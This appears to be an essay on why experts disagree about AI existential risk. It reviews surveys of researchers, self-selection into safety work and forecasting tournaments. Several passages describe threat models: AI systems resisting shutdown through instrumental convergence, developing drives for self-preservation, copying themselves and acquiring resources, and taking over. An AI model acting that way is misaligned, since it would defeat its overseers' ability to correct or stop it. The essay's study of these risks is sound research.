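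Each side also has an explanation for why the other is wrong. Dormandy (2018), in *Resolving Religious Disagreements*, notes that some atheists attribute belief in God to unreliable psychological processes, while some theists say that sin prevents unbelievers from seeing the truth. Such explanations may be correct, but she objects when people use them to dismiss every opponent in advance. A generalist can likewise use self-selection to dismiss specialists without ever looking at their arguments.

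Dormandy also points out that a bias can be reliable. Most people are inclined to trust someone who smiles at them, and this usually leads them to true beliefs. If people join a field because good evidence convinced them of a claim, the field has a reliable bias, since its members are more likely than others to accept the claim and the claim is likely to be true. So proving that a group is self-selected doesn't show that it is wrong.

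In *Spirituality, Expertise, and Philosophers*, Frances considers the opposite pressure, on theists. He assumes for the sake of argument that God exists, and still holds that theist philosophers need significant support for their belief because so many well-informed colleagues reject it. He compares them to a woman who rightly identifies a distant tree as a fir while knowledgeable friends say it is a spruce or a hemlock, and who should get a closer look before insisting. The force of the comparison depends on whether the friends have looked at the tree themselves.

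An outsider who sets philosophers of religion aside is therefore left with the opinion they started with. Among the other philosophers, about five in six of those who take a side are atheists. How far this should move the outsider toward atheism depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely such a majority would be if God did not exist than if God did. Most of these philosophers have thought about suffering and the success of science, and their views may well depend on whether God exists. If so, their majority is some evidence for atheism, but nobody has measured how much smaller it would be if God existed.

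## Who becomes an AI risk specialist, and what they estimate

The phrase "AI expert" covers at least four groups of people. Safety and governance researchers study how to keep AI systems under control and how governments and companies should manage them. Machine-learning researchers develop methods for computers to learn from data, and most don't work on catastrophic risks. Staff of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most advanced systems. A small number of philosophers study whether AI could end humanity's future. The groups overlap, but people join and leave them for different reasons. The median machine-learning researcher puts the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% to 10%, while the median among safety researchers has ranged from 10% to 30% across surveys.

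### Safety and governance researchers

Many safety and governance researchers came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to the movement, has encouraged people to work on AI risk for years, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder with similar ties, funds research in the field. Researchers also enter the field through training fellowships. Most of the safety researchers who replied to Severin Field's survey of AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had taken part in the same fellowship, ERA:AI in Cambridge.

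Newcomers who need a grant or a fellowship therefore have to be worried enough to apply, and then someone who probably shares the worry has to choose them. A researcher who comes to think the danger is small has less reason to stay. None of the surveys below reports what people believed before they joined, so we can't calculate conversion rates from them, as we can for philosophers of religion from De Cruz's counts.

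Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed this group in 2021. He wrote to people who research long-term AI topics at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely this was because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean 40%.

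At about the same time, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 75 safety and governance researchers a broader question. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including deliberate misuse as well as accidents. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%, both lower than for the narrower question, even though a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one.

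The two surveys reached different people. Of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, and their mean estimate was 80%. In the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, only one of 43 was at MIRI. But MIRI doesn't account for the whole gap, because Bensinger's median is still 26% without its staff and the people who named no employer. The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger asked for a number, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made small numbers seem normal.

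Newer estimates come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, 59 attendees agreed to publish their estimates of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so the figure for AI alone should be somewhat lower. Some respondents pointed out that humanity could lose control of its future without the outcome being bad.

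The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans toward people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention. One critic within the field thought the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and that memos circulated before the meeting had promoted some of the priorities the survey then recorded. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views earlier. Both could be right about different attendees, and the published medians don't separate the two groups.

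### Machine-learning researchers

People take up machine learning because they like the mathematics, want a well-paid job or need the methods for another science, and few need a view about extinction to do so. They are therefore the group whose opinions on the danger are least affected by worried people choosing to enter the field, although enthusiasts for the technology are probably over-represented.

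AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed these researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had not yet published the 2024 results when it described its methods in its 2025 *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022. They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

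Everyone who completed the survey answered a question about how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity in the long run. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person also received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

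| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, but researchers gave it a higher median. Different people, chosen at random, answered each question, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a loss of control brought a particular scenario to mind. The figures are therefore rough guesses, and a gap between 5% and 10% means little.

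About two-thirds of these researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Over half thought that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had.

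The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors at two of the venues, and 738 people (17%) took part. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team, in which the median was 2%. That team invited 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and 524 replied.

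### Whether worried researchers were more likely to reply

A survey about extinction might attract people who are afraid of it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, said the questions encouraged baseless speculation and left out how extinction would happen. Researchers who expected such questions may have ignored the invitation.

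AI Impacts took steps to prevent this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It offered $50 for taking part, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people could have quit over the questions about extinction. But the invitation named the researchers and linked to earlier surveys, so some recipients could have guessed that it would ask about extinction.

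Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply than average. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so a higher response rate in Asia would probably have raised the overall estimates.

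Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. So enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the overall median.

The check can't cover the 85% who never replied, and a modest difference between their views and the respondents' could change the median. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If fewer than 49% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. Women, who replied less often, did tend to expect less extreme outcomes. Only a far larger difference would overturn the broader finding that a substantial share of machine-learning researchers consider extinction a real possibility.

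The survey's funding is another possible source of bias, because it came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that this kind of funding has been easy to find, so it had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to make the sample more representative. This is a reasonable reply to concerns about the sample, but a funder's interests can also influence which questions get asked.

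### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked a different question and got what looks like the opposite result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* analyses a survey the team ran in June and July 2024 and first published in 2025. They object to crediting researchers with special knowledge of the future, and think asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. So they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words.

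Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% mentioned aligning or controlling AI, 2.0% the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% unspecified safety fears and 1.0% the loss of human agency. Someone who worries about AI escaping human control could have given any of these last four answers. Adding them to the 3.4% gives an upper limit of about 12% for the share of answers that expressed this worry.

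These results are compatible with AI Impacts' 5% median, because a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about false information. Of the eleven possible problems Grace and colleagues asked about, respondents were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The London sample is larger but probably less representative. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on a site where researchers share work before publication, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that participants probably differ from AI researchers in general. The funding came from a different source, since the team's first report, UCL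 Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists the British public research funder UKRI.

The team expected the people closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed, a pattern that sociologists have described in other fields. It believes the results support this. However, the survey compared researchers with the British public, most of whom are much more than one step removed. To show that safety specialists are overconfident because they are one step removed, someone would have to ask them the same questions.

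The researchers' split over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable matters more for self-selection. About half (51%) agreed that it is, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that powerful AI is coming can therefore lead people into safety research or into companies trying to build it.

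### People who build AI

Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it. Suppose that 30% of the people qualified to work at an AI company are worried, and that they take such jobs half as often as everyone else. Worried people would then make up only about 18% of the staff. A poll of the company would show less concern than a poll of equally qualified people outside it, even though nobody had changed their mind.

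Departures can have the same effect, because the average worry among the remaining staff falls when an unusually worried employee leaves. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and said the company had put products ahead of safety.

But some people who fear AI join the companies building it because they want careful developers to be at the forefront of the field. Leike moved to Anthropic, another company that builds advanced AI, whose founders had left OpenAI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the p(doom) of well-known people, including 10–25% for Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, 10–20% for Hinton and 10–30% for Elon Musk. The estimates range from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist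 Roman Yampolskiy. These are public statements by individuals using different definitions of doom, so they can't show what a typical employee thinks.

Surveys have found only small differences between company researchers and academics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both groups, though industry researchers were less likely to reply. In the London survey, company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry staff averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, but the sample included so few industry staff that the gap could easily be due to chance.

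The larger difference is between company staff and people who work on AI risk elsewhere. The OpenAI staff who answered Bensinger's survey gave a mean estimate of 21%, about a quarter of the mean for MIRI, though both groups had thought about the subject. People with very high estimates may avoid or leave OpenAI, and its staff may also know things about the technology that make them less afraid.

Comparing industry with academia will miss any avoidance that begins earlier. A student who fears AI may never study machine learning, and would be absent from both groups. The researchers' median estimate would then be lower than that of people who had the same training but had entered the field at random. Nobody has measured how many such students there are.

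### Philosophers who work on AI risk

None of these surveys gives separate results for philosophers. Bensinger divided his respondents into technical safety researchers and strategy researchers, and philosophers at places such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would mostly have been in the second group. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett used the definition of existential catastrophe written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded that institute.

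Philosophers who work on AI safety are probably selected in a similar way to other safety researchers, because many of them have worked for the same organisations and funders. Joseph Carlsmith was at Open Philanthropy when he wrote his 2022 paper, which sets out one of the best-known arguments that AI could seek power and destroy humanity's future. A philosopher who thinks the argument fails may write one reply, or none, and go back to another subject.

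Machine-learning researchers doubt one step in that argument. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some leading AI systems in 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers may disagree because the researchers know more about how AI systems work, or because the philosophers have spent more time thinking about what systems much more capable than today's would do.

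### People who expect human-level AI soon

Selection also affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, which influence how urgent the danger seems. AI Impacts calls people who expect it soon "optimistic", whether or not they think the result will be good. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things such as temperament. People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter AI, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. Each step raises the share of early forecasts, even if people learn nothing from entering the field.

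Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tested this on public predictions that MIRI had collected. She and a colleague sorted the predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. The AGI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier than the other AI researchers', and about 85% of AGI researchers expected it sooner than the median AI researcher did. The groups were small, though, with only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

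Grace considered three explanations. AGI researchers might underestimate how long their own project will take, as people usually do. They might be close enough to the work to see what others will notice later. Or they might have chosen the subfield because they were already optimistic, and she found it hard to imagine that this played no part. She then asked what each explanation would do to the spread of predicted dates:

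- If people underestimate their own projects, every date might move closer by the same proportion.
- If optimists choose the subfield, its forecasts should look like the early end of other AI researchers' forecasts.
- If AGI researchers know more, their forecasts might lie closer together, or leave out dates that informed people can rule out.

With this little data, all three patterns looked much the same, so she couldn't tell them apart.

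AI Impacts used the same gap to estimate how large the selection effect could be. Several other causes would also push AGI researchers toward early dates, and few would push them toward later ones, so the bias from selection is probably no larger than the gap, about two decades. This limit doesn't show that there is any bias. AGI researchers are a much smaller group than the rest of AI, so removing them barely changes the average for the others, and most of any bias must be in the AGI researchers' own estimates.

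Selection also affects which predictions get published. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people who expect human-level AI only in the distant future may never mention it, so their views are not counted as predictions. Surveys should have less of this bias because they also ask people who would not have volunteered a date.

Survey forecasts are also sensitive to wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts differ by almost 70 years, several times the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in 2015. The forecast for every task had also moved 13 years earlier since the previous year's survey.

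Attendees at the 2026 summit who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, though the correlation between the expected year and the risk was only −0.25. A field that selects people who expect AGI soon will therefore probably be somewhat more worried, even if nobody joined it out of worry.

### Two views of AI

In a survey published in 2025, Field tried to find out what explains the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) replied. Most were authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with some doctoral students and about twenty of Field's contacts. Around two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers.

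Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from the most common objections that AI researchers raised to arguments for existential risk in about forty interviews. The table gives average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
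| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks are overstated, future systems won't have their own goals, and a badly behaved system can simply be switched off. They usually wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

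The clusters are tendencies, and many people held views from both. For example, 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated in public debate and still think specialists should work on it.

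### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that very different AI systems will share some sub-goals. A system told to cure a disease and a system told to win a market would both do better if nobody switched them off and they had more computing power. Either could resist being shut down without hating people or valuing survival for its own sake.

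In Field's detailed results, 21% of participants knew the idea well or fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was nearly as unfamiliar, with 58% knowing at most the name.

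People who knew these terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. People familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to disagree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, which these figures don't support. Part of the link may also come from the few safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than anyone else.

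Some participants had presumably reached the idea of instrumental convergence without reading the safety literature. Although 63% knew at most the name, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is much of what the term means. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than others about standard machine-learning concepts.

Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But worried people also have more reason to read it, and a survey that asks everyone once can't tell the two explanations apart. Imagine 100 researchers:

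- **Reading changes nobody's mind.** At the start 50 are worried and 50 aren't. Twenty of the worried and five of the unworried read the safety literature.
- **Reading changes minds.** At the start 40 are worried and 60 aren't. Twenty-five people read the literature for reasons unrelated to worry, so ten of them are already worried, and reading persuades ten of the other 15.

At the end of both stories, 20 of the 25 readers (80%) and 30 of the 75 non-readers (40%) are worried. The first story is selection and the second is learning, but a survey taken afterwards would give the same figures for both.

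In a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues write that thinking about a subject presumably improves a person's forecasts, but that people may also think about it more because they are concerned.

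In a small experiment on learning, Field had each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rate the nine statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field couldn't show that the passages had made a difference, and the results were similar whichever passage people read.

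This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity alone keeps researchers calm. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per passage, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. A few minutes of reading is also no substitute for months of studying objections and replies. Some comments were about the passages' quality. One participant complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a trend, and more reading of the same kind would be unlikely to answer that complaint.

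Selection is easier to see when researchers survey people before they have been taught about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of people who chose to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the talks began, they put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among machine-learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The talks could not have caused this gap, but other differences between the surveys may have contributed. The wording differed slightly, the audience picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal in the meantime.

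## What happened when worried and sceptical forecasters debated AI risk

If specialists worry about AI because of what they know, outsiders who study the same arguments should come to worry too. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice by bringing together people who worry about AI and people who don't, and recording their estimates as they argued. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Goldman considered this kind of track record a novice's best evidence of expertise, although the superforecasters earned theirs on other subjects.

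### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, over periods from a couple of years to the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a later post by the institute reverses these numbers.

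The organisers advertised the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are more likely than most people to think existential risks matter. The post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited readers to fill in a form about their views on these risks. Among the experts who took part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

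The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. The published median for AI experts doesn't separate safety researchers from the rest, and some observers doubted that the group had much expertise. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a participant who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wondered whether some of the "AI experts" built robot arms and had barely encountered the arguments about extinction.

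Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them a reason to share good arguments. But nobody could check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so participants risked little by being wrong about the distant future.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. The experts' 3% is closer to the usual answer in surveys of machine-learning researchers than to the 10% to 30% in surveys of safety researchers, though those surveys used broader questions that included outcomes short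 of extinction.

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's view. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

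That pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it can outwit people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This is better evidence of error, because the organisers could already check what other people had forecast.

### Eight weeks of argument

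Critics of the tournament said that participants hadn't engaged with each other enough and that nobody had put the case for AI risk well. The Institute responded with a smaller project in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and the organisers chose them because they had given good reasons and worked well with others. The other eleven participants were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates.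 Several people in the worried group also had strong records in short-range forecasting.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

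Every forecaster estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI rules over billions of people wouldn't count, although many safety researchers would call it an existential catastrophe.

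| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the sceptics' highest estimate of the risk was still below the worried group's lowest. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

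Some of these changes had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention to AI. Of the six worried participants who became less worried, three pointed to the response from policymakers and the public. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One had come to see an AI takeover that left people alive as more likely, and the sixth gave no reason.

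The median sceptic's odds of an AI catastrophe moved by a factor of 1.2 during the debate, ending at about 1 to 830. The median worried participant ended at 1 to 4. To reach those odds, the median sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't.

### What they disagreed about

At the end of the project, each side listed the best arguments for both positions. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the lists matched well enough to show that misunderstanding was not the main problem. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the worried group's opening point, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' main argument was nearly the reverse, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong.

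Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction requires five things to happen in turn, each with a 25% chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which is the sceptics' median. Now suppose instead that survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which is close to the worried group's estimate. Two careful people could agree about many of the facts and still reach very different estimates because they disagree about which outcome needs the longer chain of events.

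The groups agreed about a good deal. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work (a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried). They also gave similar chances that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable (30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried). Several sceptics said a 1% risk of extinction was high.

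The two groups disagreed about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They also thought that killing everyone would be difficult even for a powerful AI, and that people would respond to early dangers. The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

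The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median probability was 25% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the risk estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

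The sceptics could not consistently expect their estimates to change much by 2030. The average of the estimates they might hold then, weighted by how likely they think each one is, must equal their current estimate. So someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

Each group would change its estimates most in response to its own side. If by 2030 three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 6%, and the sceptics' median wouldn't change. If the superforecasters' median rose to 5% or more, the sceptics' median would rise to 1%. The worried group would also respond to the superforecasters, but less than to the alignment researchers.

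Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly do this because they expect colleagues they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. That would be sensible, but it would make each group's agreement weaker evidence for an outsider, as with Goldman's guru and followers.

### Why so few people moved

The project is strong evidence against the idea that the gap exists only because nobody has explained AI risk to intelligent sceptics. The sceptics had heard believers make the arguments at length and could repeat most of them.

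The project is weaker evidence of how outsiders in general would respond. The organisers drew the sceptics from people whose forecasts in the tournament were still below 1%, so anyone the tournament had persuaded could not take part as a sceptic. They chose the worried participants partly because they could present worried views clearly. Both sides had therefore already considered the question and reached a firm view, so the sceptics were like the readers in the earlier example who had walked away, rather than the thousand who started.

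The worried group moved more in percentage points. The groups were equal in size, so this wasn't because one side had more people who could change their minds, as believers did among philosophers of religion. But the worried group moved partly because of the news, and in odds the two medians moved about equally, by a factor of 1.2 for the sceptics and 1.3 for the worried.

One commenter on the Institute's summary thought the result seriously weakened the worried side's case. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the commenter wrote, and one that can't persuade people chosen for their good predictions probably isn't an exception. The commenter also argued that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, since they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while the superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2%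 or 3%.

Another commenter had in effect already answered this by arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent. Refusing to trust such arguments is a good habit when the world changes slowly, but it would make a person miss a real break. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that were settled within two years (in one large project, the average question was open for 214 days). Their record shows that their habits work on questions like these, and the dispute is partly about whether AI is such a question.

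### Whose forecasts came true

The tournament's near-term questions allow a more direct comparison. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

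Neither group's forecasts were more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the rules were hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation.

The experts' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

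| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, since they all came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so an outsider can't multiply the ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Together the results are stronger evidence than one would be, but much weaker than four independent ones. The outcomes also surprised the experts, who gave each of them less than an even chance.

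By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. Their forecasts were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on green technology. Self-selection could explain both results, because a field that attracts enthusiasts will seem to forecast well whenever progress is fast. Better knowledge of AI could also explain the experts' success there, but we can't tell the two explanations apart from four results that all came out on the high side.

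The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the others. With only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship. But an outsider can't defend either the 3% or the 0.38% by saying that the better forecasters chose it.

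### Newer forecasts of AI progress

In November 2025 the Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy for new forecasts roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too. The superforecasters don't always expect AI to progress most slowly, and they expected the fastest progress in forecasting, the one skill in which they are the specialists. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that their median date for AI to beat top human forecasters on a standard test was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public.

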